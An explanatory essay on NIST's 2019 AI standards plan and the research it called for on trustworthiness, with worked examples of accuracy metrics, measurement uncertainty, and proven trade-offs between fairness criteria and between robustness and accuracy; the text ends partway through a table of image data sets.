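# Building trustworthiness into AI standards: the research need NIST named in 2019 and what followed

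## What it takes to put a property into a standard

In artificial intelligence (AI), trustworthiness is a collective name for the properties that give people grounds to rely on a system, such as accuracy and resistance to attack. In August 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *U.S. Leadership in AI*, a plan for federal work on AI standards. The plan names trustworthiness as one of nine areas for standards and recommends research on how such properties could enter standards in practice. Research is needed because it is hard to turn a word like "accurate" or "secure" into a provision that a laboratory can check, even though nobody objects to the property itself.

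### Standards and the bodies that write them

The plan takes its definition of a technical standard from Guide 2, a vocabulary that the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish together. Under Guide 2, a standard is a document that its drafters have agreed on by consensus and a recognised body has approved. It gives rules, guidelines or characteristics that people can use again and again. Because a standard can consist of guidelines, it doesn't have to contain any requirement that a product could fail.

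Circular A-119 from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House's budget office, sets out US federal policy on standards. The current version (OMB, 2016) counts many things as standards, including definitions of terms, test methods, sampling procedures, product dimensions and organisations' management practices. It excludes institutional codes of ethics, so a company's published AI principles do not qualify.

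Committees write standards. ISO and IEC have had a joint subcommittee for AI since October 2017, and the engineers' association IEEE began a series of projects on ethical questions in AI in 2016. In the United States, private bodies do most of the standards work, while federal agencies contribute expertise and use the results. For a body's output to count as a "voluntary consensus standard", OMB expects its procedures to be open to interested parties, to keep any single interest from dominating, and to provide due process and a route of appeal. Consensus means general agreement, not necessarily unanimity, so most of the competing firms on a committee have to be able to accept its definition of, say, explainability.

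Most standards are voluntary, so a company may ignore them unless a legislature or regulator cites them in a rule or a buyer writes them into a contract. World Trade Organization rules use a separate term, "technical regulation", for a document whose product requirements are compulsory. The United States prefers voluntary standards partly because of its economic outlook, and NIST contrasts this approach with that of countries whose governments manage standards centrally. OMB also wants to spare the government the cost of writing its own standards, and it tells agencies to use voluntary consensus standards unless the law prevents it or the standard would not serve their purpose.

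NIST is the national measurement institute, part of the Department of Commerce. It is not a regulator and does not approve AI products for sale. According to NIST's *Conformity assessment* page, a 1995 law makes it responsible for coordinating federal, state and local work on standards and on checking compliance with them. NIST also does technical work, such as devising test methods for emergency-response robots, which the standards body ASTM International then took up for standardisation. For AI, it now also prepares "zero drafts", early texts that it hands to the private-sector process, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Invites New Members* reports.

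The federal centre that tests the most advanced AI models also lacks the power to compel compliance. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* observed in July 2026, when the centre was still inside NIST, that neither the government nor the AI companies were legally required to heed it. By November, the centre was an independent division of the Commerce Department with "Super Intelligence" in its name, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026).

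### Performance, process and the checking of both

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a NIST primer (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), uses a water pipe to explain the main ways of writing a requirement. A performance standard might set the pressure the pipe must withstand and the test that shows whether a sample does, leaving the maker free to choose the material and design. A design standard might instead require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which would rule out a better pipe made of stainless steel. OMB calls design standards "prescriptive" and tells agencies to prefer performance standards where feasible. The 2019 plan applies the same preference to AI, where methods change quickly and a standard tied to one of them would soon be out of date.

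For AI, the difference between process and performance standards has mattered more. A performance standard sets how well a product must work, while a process standard sets out what an organisation must do, such as assess risks, keep records, name a responsible person and review the system at intervals. A pipe maker could in principle meet a process standard and still make pipes that leak. Process standards are still useful because poor management often leads to poor products, and a committee can write one without the agreement on measurement that a performance standard needs.

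Conformity assessment is the work of showing that a product, process, system, person or organisation meets specified requirements. Someone first gathers evidence by testing a product, inspecting it or auditing the organisation behind it. Someone then decides whether the evidence suffices and issues an attestation, which may be the supplier's own declaration or a certificate from an outside body. Surveillance may follow to check that the attestation still holds, and accreditation checks the competence of those doing the assessment. A certificate therefore shows only that the specified requirements were met. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a standard that covers the safety of a coffee pot's cord but not its heating element cannot support the claim that the pot is electrically safe. An AI standard can have the same kind of gap without anyone noticing, because the parts of "explainable" or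 "resilient" are much less clear.

### Five steps from a word to a requirement

To turn a property into something a system can pass or fail, a committee must settle five things. The first is a definition of what the word covers. The second is a metric, a quantity that someone can compute from a test. The third is the test method and its data, because the same metric gives different values on different data. The fourth is measurement uncertainty, the range within which the true value plausibly lies given the result. The fifth is the threshold, the value that counts as a pass.

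NIST's *Framework for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), written by a public working group that NIST convened, covers systems such as cars or power grids, in which computers control physical parts. At the lowest level, it bases assurance on an argument about a property P, a design D and a test T. The engineer has to argue that D and T are enough to conclude that the system has P. To support this, the engineer can cite a standard that recommends T for that purpose. If no such standard exists, the engineer has to justify the choice of test without one.

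OMB says agencies ordinarily need to give mainly empirical standards for terms, units and test methods less scrutiny than standards based on less objective factors. Thresholds tend to be less objective, because setting a limit on how often a system may err requires judging the consequences of the errors and who bears them, as well as measuring how often they occur.

### "Accurate", for a program that reads X-rays

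In an invented case, a hospital wants a program that reads chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and a committee proposes requiring that it be accurate. The committee first has to define "accurate", which could mean agreement with a radiologist who looks at the same film or with the diagnosis that the patient's doctors eventually reach. These can differ. The committee chooses the radiologist's reading. Its metric is the share of films on which the program matches that reading, and it sets the pass mark at 95%.

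A worthless program can meet that requirement. If 5% of the films in the test show pneumonia, a program that calls every film clear scores exactly 95%. Three programs with very different behaviour get the same mark on a test of 20,000 films, of which 1,000 show the disease:

| Program | Diseased films missed | Healthy films flagged | Accuracy | Cost, if one miss counts as 20 false alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
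| Calls every film clear | 1,000 | 0 | 95% | 20,000 |
| Finds most cases | 100 | 900 | 95% | 2,900 |
| Finds every case | 0 | 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |

Accuracy treats a missed pneumonia and a false alarm as equally bad. The last column counts a missed pneumonia as 20 times as bad, and the programs' results then differ by a factor of 20. Measuring the programs can't determine that weight. Someone has to decide how many healthy people may go through a needless second examination to spare one patient a missed diagnosis.

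The make-up of the test set also moves the score. Overall accuracy is a weighted average:

accuracy = (share diseased × share of diseased films caught) + (share healthy × share of healthy films cleared)

A program that catches 90% of diseased films and clears 96% of healthy ones scores 95.7% and passes when 5% of the test films show pneumonia, but scores 93.0% and fails when half do. A manufacturer allowed to choose the test set can therefore influence the result.

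Size matters as well, because a test is a sample. If a program gets a share *p* of *n* randomly drawn films right, the standard error of that score is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), and about 95% of the time the true value lies within 1.96 standard errors of the score. For a score of 95%:

- with 200 films, the standard error is √(0.95 × 0.05/200), or 1.54 percentage points, which gives a range of about 92.0% to 98.0%;
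- with 20,000 films, it is 0.154 points, which gives a range of about 94.7% to 95.3%.

Testing on a hundred times as many films makes the estimate ten times more precise. (Wilson's formula, which is more reliable than this textbook one for small samples, puts the range for 200 films at 91.0% to 97.3%.) That difference can change which programs pass. A program whose true accuracy is 93% has about a one in six chance of reading 190 or more of 200 films correctly, and so of passing when it should fail. A program whose true accuracy is 97% will wrongly fail about one time in 25. With 20,000 films, both mistakes almost never happen.

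The committee could guard against lucky passes by requiring the lower end of the range, rather than the score itself, to reach 95%. By Wilson's formula, a program would then have to read 197 of 200 films correctly, or 98.5%, but on 20,000 films a score of about 95.3% would be enough. The 95% in the standard would therefore mean a different passing score for each test size, unless the standard also fixed the size.

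All this concerns accuracy over the whole set, but the hospital probably cares more about the share of pneumonia cases that the program catches. If 5% of 200 films show pneumonia, there are only ten such cases. Catching nine of them gives a rate of 90%, with a range of roughly 60% to 98% by Wilson's formula. Catching 900 out of 1,000 cases also gives 90%, but the range narrows to between 88% and 92%.

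The formula also doesn't cover every source of doubt. It measures the uncertainty from random sampling, and it assumes that the test films are a random sample of the films the program will meet in use. If all 20,000 come from one hospital and one make of scanner, the range of 94.7% to 95.3% may be quite wrong for another hospital, and more films from the same source will not help. If the radiologist whose readings serve as the reference is wrong on 2% of films, that error alone is larger than the whole range. A larger test reliably reduces only the uncertainty that comes from randomness. The framework for cyber-physical systems makes a similar distinction between this and uncertainty that comes from incomplete knowledge.

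A requirement that a laboratory could check might therefore read: on at least 20,000 films, drawn at random from the departments where the program will work and read independently by two radiologists, the program shall catch at least 90% of pneumonia cases and flag at most 5% of healthy films. The 95% range for each figure shall fall entirely within its limit. This is much more specific than "accurate", and accuracy is probably the easiest of the properties to specify this way, because it at least has an obvious metric, even if that metric is open to argument.

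### Lists of properties before 2019

Engineers working on fault-tolerant computers began explaining trustworthiness by a list decades before the 2019 plan did. A joint committee started to sort out the field's basic terms in 1980, and the best-known result is *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, a 2004 paper by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues. It defines dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted, and breaks it into availability, reliability, safety, integrity and maintainability. It adds confidentiality when security is at issue, and defines security as a composite of confidentiality, integrity and availability. The paper also compares dependability with trustworthiness and other terms then in use, and finds them essentially equivalent in their goals.

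In addition to their list, Avižienis and colleagues give a second definition, under which a system is dependable if it avoids failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. A specification must therefore set acceptable frequencies and severities of failure for named classes of faults and a given environment of use. Test inputs should be representative of real operation, which generalizes the point about the single hospital. Yet they report that after more than two decades of work on the vocabulary, no consensus had emerged on how to measure dependability and security. They also note that some attributes conflict. Availability can conflict with safety and confidentiality, for example, so designers have to trade one for another.

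The working group's 2017 framework has a shorter list of the properties that make up trustworthiness: security, privacy, safety, reliability and resilience. It clearly draws on the older work, again defining safety as the absence of "catastrophic consequences". It distinguishes reliability, which is stable and predictable performance in expected conditions, from resilience, which is the ability to withstand unexpected conditions and recover, perhaps at a lower level of performance. These definitions are usable but come without metrics or thresholds, and NIST published the document as a record of outside views, not as its official position. The 2019 plan includes accuracy and explainability, which are in neither the 2004 list nor the 2017 one.

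## What the 2019 plan asked for

On 11 February 2019, President Trump issued Executive Order 13859, which gave NIST 180 days to write a plan for federal work on standards and tools "in support of reliable, robust, and trustworthy systems" that use AI. The order mainly aimed to keep the United States ahead in AI, and it treated public trust as necessary for the country to benefit fully from the technology. The plan had to cover the government's priority needs for AI standards, the standards bodies that agencies should join to seek a leading role in technical work, and the opportunities for and obstacles to US leadership.

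NIST began on 1 May with a public request for information containing 18 questions. It extended the deadline by ten days, to 10 June, after several parties asked for more time, and counted 97 comments. The respondents in *Comments Received for RFI about Federal Engagement in Artificial Intelligence Standards* (2019) include OpenAI, Amazon, Bank of America, the privacy group EPIC and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley. A workshop on 30 May drew about 215 people in person and 210 online. NIST then published a draft on 2 July and took public comments until 19 July. It received 43, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), a presentation by Romine, the head of NIST's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST finished the plan on 9 August, a hundred days after the request, which was enough time to collect opinions about what research was missing but not to do that research.

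NIST gave less than the order had asked for on standards bodies. An appendix to the plan lists these bodies and their AI projects, but NIST deliberately prioritized none of them, reasoning that each agency should choose according to its own needs.

### The attributes, list by list

NIST wrote that trustworthiness standards "include guidance and requirements for" accuracy, explainability, resiliency, safety, reliability, objectivity and security. Later in the plan, NIST lists the same seven qualities as examples of what trustworthiness metrics should measure. A text box on trust adds accountability to the seven. The request for information gave different examples in May, and Romine showed yet another selection six months after the plan came out.

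| Attribute | Request, May 2019 | Plan's definition, August 2019 | Plan's text box, August 2019 | Romine's slides, February 2020 |
|---|:---:|:---:|:---:|:---:|
| Accuracy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Security | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Explainability | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Reliability | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Objectivity | – | yes | yes | yes |
| Safety | – | yes | yes | – |
| Resiliency | – | yes | yes | – |
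| Robustness | yes | – | – | yes |
| Accountability | – | – | yes | – |
| Transparency | yes | – | – | – |
| Privacy | yes | – | – | – |

A term missing from one list was not necessarily excluded, because NIST left all four lists open with words such as "include" or "and more". Some of the differences may also be only in wording, since robustness and resiliency overlap, as do transparency and explainability. But NIST didn't specify which terms it regarded as synonyms, and the plan's appendix of definitions covers only "artificial intelligence" and "AI system". A committee writing a requirement for resiliency would have found no definition of it in the plan.

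Objectivity is the least clear of the seven. NIST may have meant it to cover bias, since the plan's summary of ISO and IEC's work on trustworthiness mentions "unbiased" systems, but the plan doesn't connect the two terms.

### Where privacy and bias went

Neither of the plan's lists includes privacy, although the executive order had named it among the things to protect. NIST put it in a separate table, "Non-technical standards to inform policy decisions", with governance and societal and ethical considerations. NIST reasoned that technical standards cannot resolve every ethical or social question, but that non-technical standards can inform policy and human judgment.

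Privacy does not fit this category well because, by NIST's account, it already had published standards, such as ISO/IEC 27701, while trustworthiness had none. Researchers could also measure parts of privacy. In its response to the request, Google (2019) described tests for whether a model has memorised sensitive data, including membership inference, in which a tester tries to determine whether a given record was in the training set. The company also recommended training methods with mathematical guarantees of privacy, but warned that these guarantees do not cover the complete system in operation. It gave less exact advice on explainability, recommending technical detail for specialists and simpler summaries or pictures for everyone else.

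NIST's 2019 plan treats data privacy as part of data standards, and it records some consensus that any standard on handling personal information should take privacy into account. However, the plan does not list privacy among the "aspects of trustworthiness" it recommends researching.

The plan gives even less space to bias, which appears in a list of qualities a good AI standard should have, under being sensitive to ethical considerations and "identifying and minimizing bias". The plan also calls for "non-discriminatory" standards, but in the trade sense that a standard should not act as a hidden barrier to foreign products or lock in one firm's technology.

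A reviewer at the General Services Administration, the agency that handles much federal purchasing, pointed out that the July draft mentioned "fairness" only once. The reviewer asked whether standards should address it more fully, perhaps as a subject separate from trustworthiness. In the final plan, the word appears in an appendix, in the entry for AI Fairness 360, an IBM software kit that contains seventy fairness metrics.

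The difficulty with fairness was choosing among metrics. There were seventy, so a lack of them was probably not what had kept fairness off the list. Google told NIST that there was no standard definition of fairness for either human or automated decisions. It gave the example of a lender serving two groups that repay at different rates. The lender could approve loans at the same rate in both groups, or in proportion to each group's repayment rate. Reasonable people disagree about which is fairer, and NIST, as a measurement institute, has no special authority to decide.

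### Two other lists from 2019

In May 2019, 42 countries including the United States adopted AI principles from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Microsoft (2019), in its own answer to NIST's request, set out the five principles:

- AI should benefit people and the planet through inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being;
- its design should respect the rule of law, human rights, democratic values and diversity, with safeguards such as human intervention where necessary;
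- people should be able to understand and challenge outcomes based on AI;
- systems must be robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycles;
- the organisations and individuals who develop, deploy or operate AI should be accountable for its proper functioning.

A month earlier, an expert group set up by the European Commission had published ethics guidelines with seven requirements for trustworthy AI. They cover accountability; transparency; technical robustness and safety; privacy and the governance of data; people's agency and their oversight of AI; fairness, together with diversity and non-discrimination; and the well-being of society and the environment.

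Most of NIST's seven attributes would fit under one heading in each of the other two documents, the OECD's fourth principle and the European group's "technical robustness and safety". Explainability belongs with transparency. The rest of the OECD and European lists concerns people's rights, the effects of AI on society and the duties of organisations, which NIST's definition covers very little. The plan mentions accountability only in the text box. It addresses human oversight in a footnote, which advises organisations to rely on human judgment where needed in fields such as criminal justice and health care.

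The narrower list made some sense for a document about technical standards, because a laboratory can hope to test whether a program is accurate but has no way to measure inclusive growth. NIST also presented the documents as stages of one process, in which broad agreement on a core set of principles comes first and "standards flow from principles". The Center for the Governance of AI, Future of Life Institute and Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity (2019) proposed adding a bullet to the draft on systems that function "in a robust, secure and safe way", a phrase from the OECD principles, and cited the OECD principle as evidence of consensus. The final plan contains a bullet with that phrase, though NIST did not credit anyone for it.

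### Why the plan put research first

For each of its nine areas, NIST marked whether standards were available, being developed, or both. It marked eight areas as both and trustworthiness only as being developed.

That contrast is slightly overstated. An area counted as having "available" standards if a standards body had approved at least a few relevant documents, and many of these came from older technologies. The plan's example for risk management is a 2018 standard on information security, and its example for networking is a guide to wireless communication in vehicles. "Being developed" was looser still and could mean that someone still needed to start a project, although NIST noted that work had recently begun in all nine areas.

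The text around the table gives a better idea of how ready each area was. NIST judged that terminology, data, human interaction, metrics, networking and performance testing were more ready for standards than the other areas. It said that safety, risk management and "some aspects of trustworthiness such as explainability or security" were in their "formative stages" and would benefit especially from research. Safety and risk management were immature even though they already had published standards. NIST did not include accuracy among its examples of immature attributes.

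NIST argued for research because a standard written too early may not reflect the state of the technology or may rest on too little technical understanding. If a committee builds it around a poor solution, firms that follow it will invest in that solution, and better ones will have trouble gaining adoption. This could have happened in security. Google reported that even the best defences against adversarial examples were not yet reliable enough for live products. These are inputs designed to make a model fail, such as subtly altered images. A standard that required one of those defences would have certified systems that attackers could still fool.

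A performance standard would avoid part of this problem, but it would still need a test, and a test built from the attacks known in 2019 might have been a poor measure of how well a system could resist the attacks of 2021.

The plan acknowledges that a standard can also come too late, when established firms may have built so much around their own methods that nobody adopts it. NIST also quoted the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, as saying that where the law requires transparency, as it may for decisions in court, nobody can judge objectively whether an AI system complies until a standard defines transparency and how to measure it. The plan warns against standardizing both too early and too late, but it doesn't say how to weigh these risks or how to tell when there has been enough research to begin.

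### What respondents thought was ready

Google said that AI was still at "a very nascent stage". It offered its recommended practices on fairness, explainability, privacy and security as a picture of current research, and added that some of them might never be suitable for standards. It asked NIST to work towards precise definitions of those terms, because people agreed on their importance much more than on their meaning. For explainability, it proposed that NIST define the forms and levels that exist, and that agencies or other bodies with knowledge of a particular field decide which level an application needs. Because there was no dependable defence against adversarial examples, Google said that in most cases developers should not build systems where such an attack would be likely to do significant harm.

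Microsoft was more worried about standards that came too soon. It warned that interoperability standards, which let different systems exchange data, can create "innovation dead-zones" if committees write them too early. It thought it was too soon to put significant resources into standards for particular industries. It also argued that developers needed practical experience with tools before anyone could standardise metrics or evaluation methods.

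Microsoft did favour shared terminology and management standards, a kind of process standard, in the meantime. It put risk management first among the gaps that NIST should examine, arguing that it suits a technology "where the unknown is greater than the known". The argument is fair, since a company can look for and record risks that nobody yet knows how to measure, but it is also convenient for a supplier whose product performs badly. In its later comments on the draft, Microsoft (2019) added that standards work should not be limited to trustworthy AI, because technical and interoperability goals mattered too.

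IEEE-USA (2019), which represents about 200,000 engineers and other professionals, was more confident. It sent NIST a list of standards that its parent organisation was already drafting. One would describe "measurable, testable levels of transparency" so that an assessor could determine how far an autonomous system complied. Another would include procedures for testing and certifying how safely a system fails, on a scale from weak to strong. If the drafters succeeded, transparency and part of safety were much closer to a pass or fail test than the plan implied.

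These descriptions state the projects' goals, though, and the standards did not yet exist. A third project, on algorithmic bias, had the more modest aim of helping developers certify how they had worked to remove harmful bias from an algorithm, which would not show how much bias remained. IEEE also publishes standards, so it had a reason to regard the subject as ready for them. The companies' caution likewise suited their interests, but Google's remark about adversarial defences concerned a weakness in its own field and referred to published research. This makes it the strongest evidence of the three that security, at least, was not ready for standards.

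NIST similarly reported that stakeholders broadly agreed standards must take account of societal and ethical matters, but that it was unclear how, or whether there was yet a "sufficient scientific and technical basis" for writing the provisions.

### Recommendation 2 and its four tasks

The plan makes four recommendations to the federal government. The first concerns coordination among agencies, the second research on trustworthiness, the third partnerships with the private sector, and the fourth international engagement. The second recommendation consists of four tasks, and NIST suggested lead agencies for each.

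The broadest task is to plan, support and carry out the research and evaluation that technically sound standards depend on. The suggested leads are the Department of Commerce, the National Science Foundation and research funding agencies. NIST leads the Commerce Department's work on the plan, so it was largely assigning this task to itself.

The second task, the most concrete, is to develop metrics and data sets for assessing "reliability, robustness and other trustworthy attributes". Commerce and the funding agencies would lead. NIST said the approaches must be easy to understand, readily available and capable of being "put on a path to standardization". The task names robustness even though it is not among the seven attributes in the plan's definition.

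An appendix on existing tools shows that some aspects of trustworthiness had more metrics than others. Most of the metrics it describes measure whether a system gets the right answer, such as precision, the share of retrieved items that are relevant, and recall, the share of relevant items that the system retrieves. For robustness, the appendix lists a metric called CLEVER and some software for testing attacks and defences. For explainability, it refers to a Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency research programme that aimed to produce a toolkit. The appendix names no metric for objectivity.

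NIST's model for such work was the Text Retrieval Conference, which it had run since 1992 and in which research groups test their search methods on the same carefully built data. More than 250 groups had taken part by 2019, and the shared data had been credited with reviving research in the field. NIST conceded that the conference and its own robot tests were each limited to one domain. Search is also easier to evaluate than explainability, because people can usually agree on whether a document is relevant to a query.

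The third task is research to support standards for risk management, including how to identify, monitor and mitigate risks. For this task, the plan suggests only "research funding agencies" as leads, not the Commerce Department, although NIST's best-known AI document, published later, is about risk management.

The last task is to identify further research needs and approaches that could lead to scientific breakthroughs and give people confidence in AI. Commerce and the funding agencies would lead this as well. By including this task, NIST acknowledged that it did not yet know the full extent of the problem.

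### What the plan left open

NIST set no budget or deadline for any of the four tasks, and it only "suggested" lead agencies. Another part of the draft advised the government to "grow" a body of staff with the right skills. A GSA reviewer called the word "grow" ambiguous and proposed an investment of $100 million, but the final plan kept the word and gave no figure. Without budgets or deadlines, it is hard to say when an agency would have failed to follow the plan.

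NIST also did not rank the attributes, even though the order had asked for priorities. Another GSA reviewer complained that the draft's section on priorities offered only high-level principles and did not name specific areas to work on first. There is a reasonable case for not ranking the attributes, because a film recommender and a program that reads X-rays need different things, and a single ranking would serve one of them badly. The plan does tie the need for standards to the degree of risk a system presents, which helps a committee decide how urgently to write a standard for a product, but not which attribute to study first.

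The plan also gives no instruction for when attributes conflict. It includes only a general statement that system owners and users must determine which risks to accept, mitigate or avoid within existing regulations and policies. Google had given NIST several examples of such conflicts two months earlier: explaining a model's output can reveal sensitive information or help someone abuse the system, protecting privacy must be balanced against the model's usefulness, and improving one measure of fairness can make another worse. A hospital that wanted its X-ray program to explain each result without exposing the patients in its training data would have found both concerns in the plan, but no advice on what to do if it could not fully satisfy both.

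## Proofs and experiments showing that attributes can conflict, 2016 to 2021

By the time NIST finished its plan in August 2019, researchers had proved that a system can't always have every property people want from it. Most of this work concerns classifiers, which are programs that sort inputs into classes, such as X-rays with and without pneumonia. Some of the conflicts follow from arithmetic and hold for any program, or for a person doing the same job. Others appeared in experiments and may be due more to the training methods of the time.

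### Fairness against itself

The best-known conflict came out of an argument about COMPAS, a commercial program that scores criminal defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica reported that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a high-risk rating. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, answered with a different test of fairness, showing that among defendants rated high-risk, about the same share of each group went on to reoffend.

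Both sides had their figures right. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, confirmed both patterns in ProPublica's records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, whom COMPAS had scored in 2013 and 2014. She then showed that an imperfect score which passes Northpointe's test has to fail ProPublica's whenever the two groups reoffend at different rates. Her proof uses four quantities for each group:

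- the base rate, *p*, is the share of the group who reoffend;
- the positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of people flagged as high risk who reoffend;
- the false negative rate (FNR) is the share of reoffenders whom the program fails to flag;
- the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders whom it flags.

In a group of *N* people, *pN* will reoffend, and the program correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, by the definition of PPV. Dividing the mistaken flags by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who will not reoffend gives the false positive rate:

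FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, the last two factors are equal, so the false positive rates can match only if the base rates do. Two invented groups of 1,000 people show how large the gap can get:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Will reoffend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Reoffenders flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Reoffenders missed (FNR) | 100 (20%) | 40 (20%) |
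| Non-reoffenders flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Flags that are correct (PPV) | 80% | 80% |
| Non-reoffenders in the group | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, and the program misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet a person who will not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The committee could insist on equal error rates instead, say an FPR of 10% and an FNR of 20% in both groups. The PPV would then be 89% in group A and 67% in group B, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to take flags in group A more seriously.

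In the Broward County data, the base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants. Chouldechova also analyzed a simple policy in which a high-risk rating brings a longer penalty. Among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between the groups equals the extra penalty multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If a high-risk rating added 12 months, the average penalties for these people would differ by 1.8 months between the groups in the table.

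Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had proved a related result for programs that give each person a probability. They considered three conditions:

- calibration within groups, so that of the people in each group who receive a score of, say, 30%, 30% turn out to have the property in question;
- balance for the negative class, so that people without the property receive the same average score in both groups;
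- balance for the positive class, which is the same condition for people who do have it.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the available data allow perfect prediction. This holds even if the scorer knows the true probability for each combination of recorded facts. The result doesn't depend on how the scores are computed, so it applies to a panel of judges as well as to a program.

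Kleinberg and colleagues also considered approximate equality, and proved that a score can nearly meet all three conditions only when base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. But that theorem describes what happens as the permitted gap shrinks towards zero, and a standard could permit quite a large gap.

Suppose a standard allowed the positive predictive value (PPV), false negative rate (FNR) and false positive rate (FPR) each to differ by up to five percentage points between groups. With base rates of 51% and 39%, a program could have a PPV of 82.5% and an FNR of 22.5% in the group with the higher base rate, and 77.5% and 17.5% in the other. The formula linking these measures to the base rate then gives FPRs of 17.1% and 15.3%, so the program passes. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the same PPVs and FNRs give FPRs of 16.4% and 6.0%, which differ by more than five points,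 so the program fails.

A more accurate program could pass even in that case. With a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 20% in both groups, the false positive rates would be 4.2% and 1.1%, only about three percentage points apart. People in group A would still be four times as likely to receive a mistaken flag, so the same program would fail if the committee limited the ratio between the groups' rates instead of the difference. Whether approximate fairness is feasible therefore depends on the base rates, how accurate the program is, and how the committee measures the gap.

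### When one fairness criterion costs all the accuracy

A single criterion can also conflict with accuracy. "Equal opportunity" requires a program to accept qualified people at the same rate in each group. If the recorded facts determine who is qualified, a perfectly accurate program meets the criterion. In most real decisions they don't, and Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that for some populations no program that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than one that gives everyone the same answer.

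One of their examples works out neatly for 800 applicants, whom the program can tell apart only by group and by a single yes-or-no fact:

| Applicants | Number | Qualified | Most accurate decision |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Group 0, fact absent | 300 | 135 | reject |
| Group 0, fact present | 100 | 75 | accept |
| Group 1, fact absent | 200 | 150 | accept |
| Group 1, fact present | 200 | 160 | accept |

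The most accurate program gets 550 of the 800 right, or 68.75%. It accepts all 310 qualified people in group 1 but only 75 of the 210 in group 0. It could equalise those acceptance rates by also accepting the 300 applicants in the top row, but it would then accept everybody and get 520 right, or 65%. It could instead turn away qualified people in group 1 until their acceptance rate fell to group 0's, which would reduce the number of correct decisions by about 137. Mixtures of the two methods do no better than 65%.

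In this example, the program can't reliably tell which of the 300 applicants in the top row are qualified (45% are). More informative data about them would ease the conflict. Pinzón and colleagues also give a condition under which equal opportunity leaves room for useful accuracy. But their theorem means that a committee requiring both equal opportunity and a minimum accuracy can't assume that some program will meet both requirements for any given population.

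### Accuracy against resistance to attack

The most successful defence against adversarial examples was adversarial training, in which developers repeatedly look for the small change to each training input that does the most harm and train the model on the changed inputs. But the resulting models usually made more mistakes on ordinary inputs.

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, suggested that a trade-off between robustness and accuracy might be unavoidable, and built a toy problem in which it is. Each input belongs to one of two classes, labelled *y* = +1 and *y* = −1. It has one strong feature, which equals *y* with probability *p*, say 95%, and otherwise equals −*y*. It also has *d* weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean *ηy* and variance 1, where *η* is small.

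Averaging many weak features predicts the class well, even though each one alone is barely better than chance. With 10,000 weak features and *η* = 0.03, the average has a mean of 0.03 or −0.03, depending on the class, and a standard deviation of 0.01. A classifier that uses the sign of that average is right more than 99% of the time, compared with 95% using the strong feature alone.

An attacker who may change every feature by 2*η*, here 0.06, can make the weak features look exactly as if they came from the other class, while the strong feature, at +1 or −1, hardly changes. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs a classifier still gets right under such an attack. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's ordinary accuracy is at least 1 − *δ*, its robust accuracy is at most *p*/(1 − *p*) × *δ*. For *p* = 0.95 this bound is 19*δ*, so a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy has a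 robust accuracy of at most 19%.

Of 10,000 inputs, about 500 have a misleading strong feature. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes at most 100 mistakes, so it must get at least 400 of those 500 right, which it can do only by following the weak features. It therefore follows the weak features in at least 80% of the cases where they disagree with the strong one. After the attack, the 9,500 inputs whose strong feature is correct look just like these disagreements, except that the weak features are now wrong. The classifier still follows the weak features at least 80% of the time, so it gets at most 20% of these inputs right, or 1,900 of the original 10,000.

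Accepting slightly lower accuracy allows much higher robust accuracy. A classifier that is 96% accurate can have a robust accuracy of up to 76%, while one that uses only the strong feature scores 95% on both. More data would not remove this tradeoff, because the theorem holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the data distribution. The theorem does assume that the attacker can reverse the weak features and that the strong feature is sometimes wrong.

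Tsipras and colleagues also trained models on real images. Adversarial training improved ordinary accuracy when there were few training examples, especially on handwritten digits, but lowered it when the models were trained on the full data sets. They considered the toy problem a plausible explanation, but a proof about an invented distribution can't establish that real images behave the same way.

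### The reply from real images

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) tested that assumption on four sets of images. They measured the distance between two images as the largest difference at any pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. If images from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart, there is a perfectly accurate classifier that no change smaller than *r* can fool.

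The proof uses a classifier that assigns each input to the class with the closest member. If an attacker moves an image by less than *r*, the image is still less than *r* from its own class and more than *r* from all the others, so the classifier gives the same answer. The proof does not apply to the toy problem because its two classes overlap.

In all four data sets, the smallest distance between training images of different classes was at least three times the size of a typical attack:

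| Data set | Typical attack | Smallest distance between classes | Ordinary training: accuracy / under attack | Robust training: accuracy / under attack |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.737 | 99.5% / 86.0% | 99.6% / 98.7% |
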